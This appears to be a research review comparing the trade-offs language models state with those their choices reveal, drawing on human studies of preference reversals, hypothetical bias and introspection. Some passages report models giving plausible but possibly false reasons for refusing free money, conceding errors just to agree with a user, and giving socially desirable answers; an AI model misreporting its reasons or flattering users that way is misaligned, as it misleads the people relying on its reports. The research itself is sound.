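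The personas are the closest thing in the study to stated priorities, although the researchers, not the models, wrote them. When instructed to care only about the environment, the models had an average environmental weight of 0.95 in the battery, 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The battery result would not have predicted how poorly the instruction worked in the common-pool game.

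## What has research on people found about stated and chosen trade-offs?

Psychologists and economists have compared people's stated and chosen trade-offs since at least the early 1970s. They have tested whether people put higher prices on the options they choose, whether hypothetical answers match real payments, and whether people can describe the priorities behind their own decisions. Stated and chosen trade-offs often differ, so a gap between a language model's stated and choice-revealed rates would not by itself make the model unusual.

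### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), students chose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 for the safer one and $3.94 for the riskier one.

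Many students chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. Pricing a rejected option above the chosen one is called a *preference reversal*. If the students had used the same exchange rate between the chance of winning and the size of the prize for both answers, they would have put the higher price on the bet they chose.

In the first experiment, 173 students made their choices, did about an hour of other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet. All the money was imaginary. They chose the safer bet in about half the pairs but priced it higher in only 12 percent. In the second experiment, 66 students named the highest price they would pay to play. In the third, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money and could win up to $8. They went through all the choices and prices three times. Only the last round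 counted, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before it began.

The table shows how often the bet that students had turned down got the higher price, calculated from the published proportions.

| Experiment | After choosing the safer bet | After choosing the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary money | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary money | 51% | 27% |
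| Selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

Careless mistakes would produce some reversals, but they don't explain this pattern on their own. Suppose a share p of the students truly prefers the safer bet, and everyone sometimes makes mistakes in choosing or pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that p(1 − p) would have to be between 0.27 and 0.32 to produce their results, but it can't exceed 0.25. Indifference between the bets doesn't explain the reversals either. In the first experiment, students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the choices of the safer bet that they later reversed averaged 3.1, as high as the ones they stuck to.

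The proposed explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above the expected payout for the riskier bets and 7 cents below it for the safer ones. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, also supports this explanation. The size of the possible losses strongly influenced which bet students chose (a correlation of 0.82 across pairs) but had no such effect on which bet they priced higher. The size of the prizes influenced which bet they priced higher (0.55) but not which they chose (−0.03).

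Reversals can cost money. A person might price the riskier bet at 900 points and the safer one at 500 but prefer to play the safer one. They could buy the riskier bet for 900, swap it for the safer one, and sell that for 500, losing 400 points each time. After the real-money experiment, the experimenter interviewed 11 students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this *money pump*. The other two insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings.

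In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, so the effect isn't confined to students or people new to gambling.

### What is it worth to prevent a road death?

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a reprint of a paper from 1988, found a similar gap when people traded lives against money. One problem told participants that about 600 people die each year on Israel's roads and described two safety programs:

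| Program | Expected deaths per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

Asked to choose, 67 percent took program X. It costs $43 million more than program Y and prevents 70 more deaths, so the extra cost per death prevented is

($55 million − $12 million) / (570 − 500) = about $614,000.

Anyone who chooses X acts as though preventing a death is worth at least that much.

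Other participants answered a matching question, which presented the same problem with one of the four figures missing and asked them to fill it in so that the two programs would be equally good. If X's cost is missing and someone writes $30 million, they value preventing a death at ($30 million − $12 million) / 70, or about $257,000. At its actual cost of $55 million, X would be too expensive for them. Only 4 percent of the matching answers implied a preference for X. Nearly everyone who answered the matching question therefore valued preventing a death at less than $614,000, while most people who chose between the programs valued it at more.

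If w is the money value of preventing one death, the better program is the one with the lower total of

cost + w × deaths.

If a person used the same w for both tasks, their choice and matching answer would fall on the same side of $614,000. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the weight depends on the task, which they call *contingent weighting*. People give more weight to the more important attribute when they choose than when they match. A chooser can pick the program that saves more lives, which is easy to justify. Matching requires them to work out how much money makes up for a death, which draws attention to the cost.

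The experiment shows that two reasonable ways of asking can produce opposite majorities on the same policy decision. It doesn't show how large the gap is, because a choice of X is compatible with a value of $700,000 or $7 million, and different people answered the two versions.

### Do the weights change, or is the comparison hard?

Preference reversals may occur even when people's weights stay the same. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, explain them by how hard the options are to compare. Two options are easy to compare when one is better in every respect or when they are alike in most respects, and hard to compare when each has large advantages over the other.

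A 19 percent chance of $23.50 and a 94 percent chance of $4.75 are both worth about $4.47 on average. To price the first bet, people compare it with a list of sure payments from $0 to $23.50. A small chance of a large prize is very different from a sure payment, so they are unsure which payment matches it, and their answers shift toward the middle of the list, $11.75, which makes the price too high. The second bet is almost a sure payment, so the comparison is easier and its price shifts less. Any shift would lower the price, because the middle of its list is only about $2.38. The riskier bet can therefore get the higher price even from people who prefer the safer one.

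According to this account, changing the units should remove the reversal. Instead of naming a sure payment that is as good as each bet, people can name an equally good chance of winning $24. The riskier bet is more like a chance of winning $24 than the safer bet is, so the safer bet becomes harder to value. Shubatt and Yang tested this with 151 people and real stakes. On average, participants favored the safer bets when they chose and the riskier bets when they valued them in dollars. When they valued the bets in chances of winning $24, they favored the safer bets again.

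The same thing happened with delayed payments, such as $8.25 in 30 days and $27 in 750 days. People tended to choose the earlier payment but put a higher present value on the later one, and the disagreement disappeared when they valued both in days of waiting. As the theory predicts, participants' uncertainty also depended on the unit. On average, they were 56 percent more uncertain about the riskier bets than the safer ones when the unit was dollars, and 16 percent less uncertain when it was chances.

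These two accounts differ on which answer to trust. In Shubatt and Yang's account, a single choice between two options is noisy but unbiased, and the distortion arises when people value an option against a list. By that reasoning, most people in the road-safety problem value preventing a death at more than $614,000. In Tversky and colleagues' account, people give extra weight to the more important attribute when they choose, so their choices may be no closer to their considered values than their matches are. The change-of-units experiments support Shubatt and Yang's account for bets and delays, but they don't test trade-offs between lives and money.

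Either account could apply to a language model, because both concern the way a question presents the options. A model that prices a bet is also shown the prize, and a model that chooses between safety programs can also pick the one that saves more lives without considering anything else. The pull toward the middle of a price list is less likely to affect a model if researchers present each sum in a separate context, because the model is then never shown the rest of the list.

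A model that answers each question in a fresh context also can't compare its answers. Nine of the 11 students changed at least one answer after the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, so a model's reversals could persist where a person would correct theirs.

### Hypothetical and real payments

*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) pooled earlier experiments and concluded that people overstate their values by a factor of about 3 on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy and colleagues, 2005) found a median ratio of stated to actual value of 1.35 across 28 studies.

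These results are compatible because Murphy and colleagues also found that a few ratios were far larger than the rest. For example, five studies with ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 10 would have a median of 1.35 and an average of about 3. So the typical bias is modest, but a single study can be badly wrong.

Researchers still dispute the causes of this bias. A hypothetical payment costs nothing, so people may forget their budgets, try to look generous, or exaggerate to get a project approved. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people answered choice questions than when they had to name an amount. They also found some sign that using student participants increased the bias, but studies with students tended to test people in groups, so they couldn't separate the effect of using students from the effect of group testing.

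The bias leaves the exchange rate between two goods unchanged if people overstate the value of both by the same proportion. Suppose people say they would pay $150 for good A and $75 for good B, but actually pay only $100 and $50. They overstate both dollar values by half, but one A is worth two B by either measure. If people exaggerate more for clean air than for coffee, the stated exchange rate between those goods is wrong as well.

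Real money doesn't necessarily make people's answers consistent. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, students who had chosen the safer of two bets still set a higher selling price on the riskier one 56 percent of the time when the money was real and 83 percent when it was imaginary. The money may not explain the difference, since the real-money group was small and had much more coaching.

Nor is real behavior automatically the better guide to what people value. Abdel Haq and colleagues give the example of dangerous jobs, from which economists infer the value people place on longer life. Suppose a job pays $1,000 a year more than a safer one and adds a 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year. Across 10,000 workers, the extra pay comes to $10 million and one more worker dies, so the implied value of a life is $10 million. But if the workers believe that the added risk is 1 in 2,000, they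 are acting on a value of only $2 million. (These figures are invented.)

People are poor at judging small changes in risk, so an error of this kind is plausible. People who take dangerous jobs may also care less about risk than most, and the jobs differ in other ways that affect pay. A hypothetical choice between two described lives avoids these problems because the researcher controls what differs and the respondent doesn't have to judge any probabilities. However, the respondent's answer has no real consequences, unlike a worker's choice of job.

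Hypothetical bias has no exact counterpart in language models because they have no money of their own to lose. The closest equivalent is the difference between what a model chooses in a written case and what it does in a task. Abels and colleagues found that the models they tested were more selfish in games than in choice tests. The tokens were worth nothing to the models in either setting, so what a player gives up by being generous can't explain the difference, though it might in a person.

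A model could still inherit people's hypothetical bias through its training text. When Abdel Haq and colleagues had GPT-5.4 choose between life stories as an American adult might, its direct choices implied a value of longevity within 50 percent of the human estimate, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model can't have copied the human result, because the survey was unpublished at the time, but the people surveyed were also answering hypothetically. The agreement suggests that GPT-5.4 can imitate the trade-offs people make on a questionnaire, which may differ from those they make with their own income and health.

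### How well do people know their own weights?

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgments. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarizes the argument as saying that people rely on theories about what should have mattered, so their explanations are accurate when the theories are correct and wrong when the real cause isn't obvious. In a well-known demonstration, passers-by compared identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position when asked for a reason.

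Few people would think of position as an influence, though, so missing it doesn't show that they are equally wrong about causes they do consider, such as price or quality. Researchers test this in people much as Plunkett and colleagues did in language models, by comparing reported weights with weights fitted to judgments. Chen and colleagues describe the human self-insight found this way as real but partial. They also point out that a poor match can occur without a lack of insight, if the person judges inconsistently or the researcher measured something other than what the person had in mind.

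*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that people's choices are inconsistent. More than 400 people decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. The patients differed on eight features, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

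Participants who completed all five sessions also scored how strongly each feature had influenced them, on a scale from −3 to 3. Keswani and colleagues compared these scores with the importance of each feature in a logit model fitted to the person's choices. The two differed most for the people whose answers had been most stable. These people relied on very few features but reported that several others mattered too.

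Such a report could badly distort an exchange rate. For example, a participant might decide almost entirely by years of life gained and time on the waiting list, but give those two features a score of 3 and the other six a score of 1. Read as weights, these scores would mean that each main feature counts three times as much as each minor one, even though the minor ones hardly affect the participant's choices. The scale contributes to the problem, because 3 to 1 is the largest ratio it allows between two features with scores above zero.

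### Describing one's preferences to an AI system

Two studies from 2026 tested whether people's descriptions of their preferences are useful to an AI system. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's 13 choices, and another received the instructions. Both then predicted the person's decisions on 13 new pairs.

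The copy that saw the choices was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the copy that read the instructions. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the written instructions. Two choices reveal very little about someone's attitude to risk, so much of the accuracy in both cases may come from what Claude would expect of anyone.

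The choices also had the advantage of sharing a format with the new questions. Two of the new questions repeated old ones with ten times the money, and several others were slight variations on old ones. With such similar questions, a lead of three percentage points is small. People's own inconsistency probably limited the accuracy of both predictions.

People seem to have struggled mainly with putting their preferences into words. When an AI system wrote the instructions, those instructions predicted people's decisions about as well as the past choices did. The disadvantage of written instructions was larger for people who more often broke the standard rules of expected utility, perhaps because their behavior is harder to summarize.

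Individual results varied widely around the averages. Choices were the better predictor for about half the participants, instructions were better for a quarter, and the two did equally well for the rest. When participants decided which kind of information to provide, they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance, so people may not know whether their own descriptions are reliable.

Chen and colleagues studied people's preferences about AI responses, using a public dataset called PRISM. In it, 1,396 participants rated how important they found seven attributes, such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then held several conversations in which up to four language models answered the same opening message, and scored each response.

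Whether the stated priorities matched the scores depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. People who gave an attribute high priority tended to prefer responses from models that *other* participants saw as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on a measure calculated from the text. A person may sincerely value informative answers and reward the ones that seem informative to them, even if those answers don't score higher on a word-based measure of informativeness.

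Participants' concrete requests predicted the weight they gave to length better than their abstract priorities did. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Their priorities among the seven attributes did not predict this weight, though the survey had never asked about length.

Still, none of this personal information helped much in predicting which response someone would choose. The largest improvement was 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of the participants as a whole. The typical participant had only six conversations, which is too few to estimate individual weights well.

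Concrete questions seem to work better for language models too. Models' ratings of specific actions have predicted their choices better than their rankings of abstract values have. Nisbett and Wilson's argument also has a parallel in models, because a model asked about its priorities can answer with a plausible theory of what a sensible adviser would care about.

However, the participants in both studies could partly observe themselves, which a model that reports its weights in a fresh context can't do. The lottery participants had their past choices on the screen when they described their preferences, and the kidney participants had just spent five sessions making decisions.

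Developers can also train a model's reports directly. They could make the reports more accurate, as Plunkett and colleagues did, or they could train a model to say that all lives count the same and not check whether its choices match. People learn which answers others approve of, but nobody can adjust a person's answers as precisely or quickly.

Sample sizes aren't comparable between people and models either. A study of 267 people covers 267 sets of preferences, and the differences between them help show how common a gap between stated and chosen trade-offs is. Running one model 267 times measures that model more precisely, but it is still only one case, and the model's successor may have different exchange rates.

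## Why do a model's two rates differ?

A model's stated and choice-revealed rates could differ for at least four reasons. The model may lack access to what drives its choices. The two kinds of question may lead it to weigh different considerations, so that neither answer misreports the other. Training may have taught it to give acceptable answers when asked directly about value. Or the model may have no stable rate, in which case the one inferred from its choices is a product of forcing it to choose.

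Several of these explanations could be true of the same model, but they call for different remedies. Training a model to report its weights should help if it lacks access to them, but not much if the weights change whenever the wording does.

### No access to what drives the choices

If a model lacks access to the causes of its choices, it should misreport those causes even when the question is about those same choices and no answer is embarrassing. The experiments that gave models the random tastes of invented characters met both conditions. Early in its training, Qwen3 32B made choices that followed the given weights well but reported those weights badly, as this explanation predicts. After more training it reported them accurately, so the lack of access isn't a fixed limit of language models.

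*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) presents a more ambiguous case. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acted as a user's assistant and accepted or rejected money for waiting, walking, going hungry or taking a painful electric shock. Each model tended to reject or undervalue free money, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, in at least one of these situations. When the researchers asked why, models often answered that the offer was suspicious. But when the models reasoned before deciding whether to wait, five of the six turned down free money much less often or not at all.

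If suspicion had caused the refusals, reasoning should have given the models more opportunity to act on it. The explanation may therefore have been plausible but not the real cause, although reasoning might also have led the models to set aside a real suspicion.

One way to test whether a model has access to its own preferences is to have it predict which of two specific options it would pick. If its predictions are accurate, and better than another model's guesses about its choices, but its stated rate still differs from the rate its choices imply, the gap must have a cause other than lack of access.

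### Different considerations

When Yamin and colleagues asked a model how heavily medical errors should count, its answer could have been sincere even if the model did not use those weights to judge whether a patient was likely to be ill. If this explains the gap, the gap should shrink when the two questions match in role, amounts and wording. The question format should also shift answers in a consistent direction, as it does when people give more weight to the more important attribute in choosing between options than in adjusting one option to equal another.

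Both predictions have some support. When both questions concerned the same action, models usually chose the action they had rated higher. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post about unfinished work, reports the reversal described in its title, which psychologists also found in students. The author is unsure how to interpret the result and suggests repeating the test with less familiar gambles. This would be worthwhile because the classic gambles may be in a model's training data, and the model might be reproducing the textbook result.

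If the gap persisted after researchers closely matched the two questions, that would count against this explanation. Researchers could also show the model both of its answers and ask whether one is wrong, but this would be a weaker test because a model may concede an error just to agree with the user.

### Acceptable answers

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of. Language models could acquire it from *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a raw text predictor (a *base model*) into an assistant that follows requests. If this bias explains the gap between the two rates, the gap should be largest on questions with one clearly acceptable answer, such as whether human lives have equal worth, and small on questions such as how much the view from a hotel room is worth.

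Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how much models' answers shift when a prompt tells them to make the best possible impression. Nine models answered a personality questionnaire in the roles of 50 invented people, once under that instruction and once under an instruction to answer honestly. The instruction to make a good impression shifted answers a lot when the models rated statements one at a time, but much less when they compared two about equally desirable statements. These comparisons still largely recovered the assigned personalities.

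A forced choice between lives may work in a similar way. If equal numbers of Japanese and American patients are at stake, the acceptable answer is that they count the same. A direct question allows that answer, but a forced choice doesn't, so something else has to determine which group the model picks. This would produce the kind of gap that people suspect in GPT-4o. However, the experiment shows only that models can give more flattering answers on request, not that their ordinary answers are already flattering.

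Training also probably affects more than the answers to direct questions. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) tested eleven Mistral, Llama and Qwen models with *factorial surveys*, which ask for ratings of people or situations described by several attributes. The researcher then estimates how much each attribute changes the rating, much like estimating attribute weights from choices. With people, the method reduces social desirability bias because it hides what the study is about.

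In one survey, people and models played a landlord and rated how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing, on a five-point scale. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who were not trans, while the instruction-tuned models rated trans women the same or up to 0.15 points higher. But the models still showed stereotypes in two less direct tests. They tended to choose stereotyped answers to questions that gave too little information to answer, and they wrote more toxic continuations of texts about African Americans than of texts about European Americans.

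Weeber and colleagues suggest that the explicit mention of a marginalized group triggers socially desirable answers that the models learned after their initial training. They didn't train any models themselves to check this, and their results for trans women give it only mixed support. The instruction-tuned version gave a higher rating than its base model in three of five pairs and a slightly lower one in the other two. (The base models also gave many unusable answers.)

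If the suggestion is right, training could distort choice-revealed rates as well as stated ones. GPT-4o's choices favored Pakistani lives over American ones, and in an informal test GPT-5 valued white lives far less than other lives. Both results could be signs of a trained tendency to favor groups that people often treat badly. This is speculative, and it wouldn't explain why GPT-4o also favored Japanese lives over American ones.

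A gap that was just as large for harbour views as for human lives would count against social desirability as the main explanation.

### No stable rate

A model can have an exchange rate only if its choices are somewhat consistent. If it prefers A to B, it should also prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B. *Incoherent Values?*, a MINT Lab study by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), tested whether models' choices follow this pattern.

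The researchers started with outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing a single property. For example, one original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The worst version is a faint flicker of contentment, and the best is happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt. The researchers kept 100 of these seven-step ladders after people and GPT-5.5 checked them.

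Each model then compared every step with the same 30 outside outcomes, making 20 forced choices per pair as in the original study. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each with seven win rates. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. But when they compared the steps with outcomes outside the ladder, an average of 40.5 percent of the curves fell at least once. In an example from the MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?* slides, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between a person's happiness and saving one alligator from death. It became less likely to choose the happiness at two points as the happiness increased, including the final step to the most intense happiness of the person's life.

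The table shows the percentage of curves with at least one fall.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0 | 19.9 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 20.5 | 29.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 28.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 74.7 | 41.8 |
| Mistral Small | not tested | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0 | not tested |
| Ministral 3B | 41.8 | not tested |
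| GLM-4.5 Base | 89.9 | not tested |

Reasoning reduced the violations in five of the six models tested with and without it. Model size did not reliably predict performance, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in both settings. Falls were least common on ladders about life and species (32 percent without reasoning and 11 percent with it) and among the most common on ladders about personal freedom (62 and 61 percent). However, these categories had only four and three ladders, respectively.

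In these figures, a drop from 95 to 90 percent counts as a violation even though the model still strongly prefers A+ to B. The share of curves in which A beat B but A+ lost to B can't be higher than the figures in the table, and it may be much lower.

The result for GLM-4.5 Base is especially easy to misread because the researchers scored this model from its exact probabilities, so even a tiny drop counts as a fall. Its curves fit a steadily rising pattern about as well as any other model's. The MINT Lab seems to overstate the result when it treats it as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many possible characters.

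The test can also be too lenient. If a model ignored the content and always answered "A", each option would win half the comparisons at every step, so all the model's curves would be flat and pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the flattest curves of any model, but some of its success may come from comparisons so lopsided that no step on the ladder could change the answer.

Fitted utilities predict choices the researchers held back, which wouldn't be possible if the model's answers were arbitrary. This is the main reply to the view that forced choice manufactures preferences. Ajayi and colleagues predicted such choices from the step on the ladder and the outside outcome. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder option and one in which it didn't, their predictions ranked the two correctly 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.4 percent when they shuffled the steps. The fitted utilities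 in *Utility Engineering* also predicted held-back choices well.

The reply works for the order of a model's preferences, but less well for its exchange rates. Most pairs in such a test aren't close, so a rough order predicts them well, but an exchange rate depends on the close pairs, where a small shift changes the answer. The ladders also don't test numerical rates directly, because they vary an outcome's quality and leave out outcomes that differ only in amount.

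### How far a price can move

*Cash or Comfort?* measures numerical rates. Cedro and colleagues offered the models rewards from €0.10 to €1,000, repeated each offer five times, and fitted a logit model to find each model's indifference point. They then varied the prompt. The table gives the implied price of a 60-minute wait in euros.

| Model | Original prompt | Reasoning first | User writes in first person | Prompt in Dutch |
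|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | under 0.10 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 1.51 | 4.41 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 3.23 | 2.49 | 10.88 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 0.55 | 2.93 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 10.50 | 6.74 | 29.99 |

Most models switched sharply from refusing to accepting as the reward rose, so the price for any one prompt was usually precise. GPT-4o's price of €5.32, for example, had a standard deviation of only €0.30. But the price varied across prompts, so a stated price could match a model's choices under one wording and be far off under another.

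Some of these changes could be reasonable. For example, a doctor's appointment may be worse to delay than a haircut. But when the appointment was with a doctor, Mixtral's price rose from €7.95 to €31.98, while Claude's fell from €11.09 to €7.95. A hundredfold increase for a user who writes in Dutch is even harder to justify.

While debugging, the researchers also found an offer that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted or rejected depending on a single space in the prompt, even with sampling randomness turned off. Without that randomness, a model gives whichever answer is more probable, so near the indifference point a shift from 50.1 to 49.9 percent is enough to reverse its answer. The flip shows that the answer was fragile, but not that the indifference point had moved far. The changes across languages are much stronger evidence against a stable rate.

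A nearly constant price doesn't necessarily reflect a real trade-off either. Llama's price stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in every English version, but the model would also accept about €1 for waiting as long as five hours. It may have been responding to the change from "0 euros" to "1 euros" in the prompt rather than weighing money against time.

Tests of abstract values have a similar problem. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) reports that measured values vary widely when only the form of the prompt or the options changes, and that they correlate only weakly with preferred actions.

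This explanation would fail for any model that kept the same rate across wordings, option orders and languages and also responded sensibly to the amounts.

### One token or a reasoned answer

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured preferences from a single output token. Twelve models chose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measured risk. The prompt ended with "I choose Option" so that the next token would be "A" or "B".

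A model calculates the probability of each possible token from a score, using the same formula as a logit model, so the difference between the scores for "A" and "B" can serve as a difference in utility. For seven open models, the researchers read the scores directly. For the five closed models, they mainly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers. They averaged over both option orders and fitted the utility

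V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk.

All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. For a portfolio with a return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30, GPT-4o's β of 0.007 implies that it would give up about 4 percentage points of return to reduce the standard deviation to 20. Qwen3 14B's β of 0.003 implies that it would give up only about 1.6.

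Averaged over both orders, the models' choices always favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely formed cycles. But when the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models put an average of more than 95 percent of the probability on one label. The forced choice did create a preference here, and only averaging over both orders removes it. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals also changed the odds between those two. For Gemma 4 31B, the average score on this test corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change.

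Fine-tuning may reduce this instability. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose with a β of 0.0045, and its choices between new portfolios implied a β of 0.00456. It also became almost equally likely to choose either of two identical portfolios. The researchers didn't ask the model to describe its attitude to risk, so we don't know whether that description changed too.

A single-token choice and a reasoned statement probably do not come from quite the same process. The same network produces both, but a model that reasons can write down a principle and then apply it, because each new token depends on the text before it. Buchanan and Foster say they measure the default preference before a model reasons, and they leave open whether it survives reasoning. In *Cash or Comfort?*, reasoning lowered the price of a wait in all six models. The drop was slight in most, but in Mixtral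 the price fell from €7.95 to €0.55.

Researchers could separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the question by collecting both choices and stated rates with and without reasoning. If the gap between the two rates disappeared whenever the model used the same amount of reasoning for both, we would not need to suppose that it misreports its choices.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations also predict different results when researchers repeat the questions, train the model on accurate self-reports, or allow the answer "equal". This training has made self-reports more accurate, while the effect of allowing a neutral answer has depended on which question included it. In the table, "repetition" means asking both questions many times in fresh contexts and averaging the answers.

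| Explanation | Repetition | Training on accurate self-reports | Allowing "equal" in both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to what drives the choices | The gap remains | The gap shrinks | Little change |
| Different considerations | The gap remains | Little change while the questions still differ | Little change |
| Acceptable answers | The gap remains | The gap shrinks if training rewards accuracy over approval | The gap shrinks where "equal" is the acceptable answer |
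| No stable rate | The gap settles for one wording but changes with the next | Reports match choices only in wordings like those used in training | Many choices become "equal", leaving no clear rate to compare |
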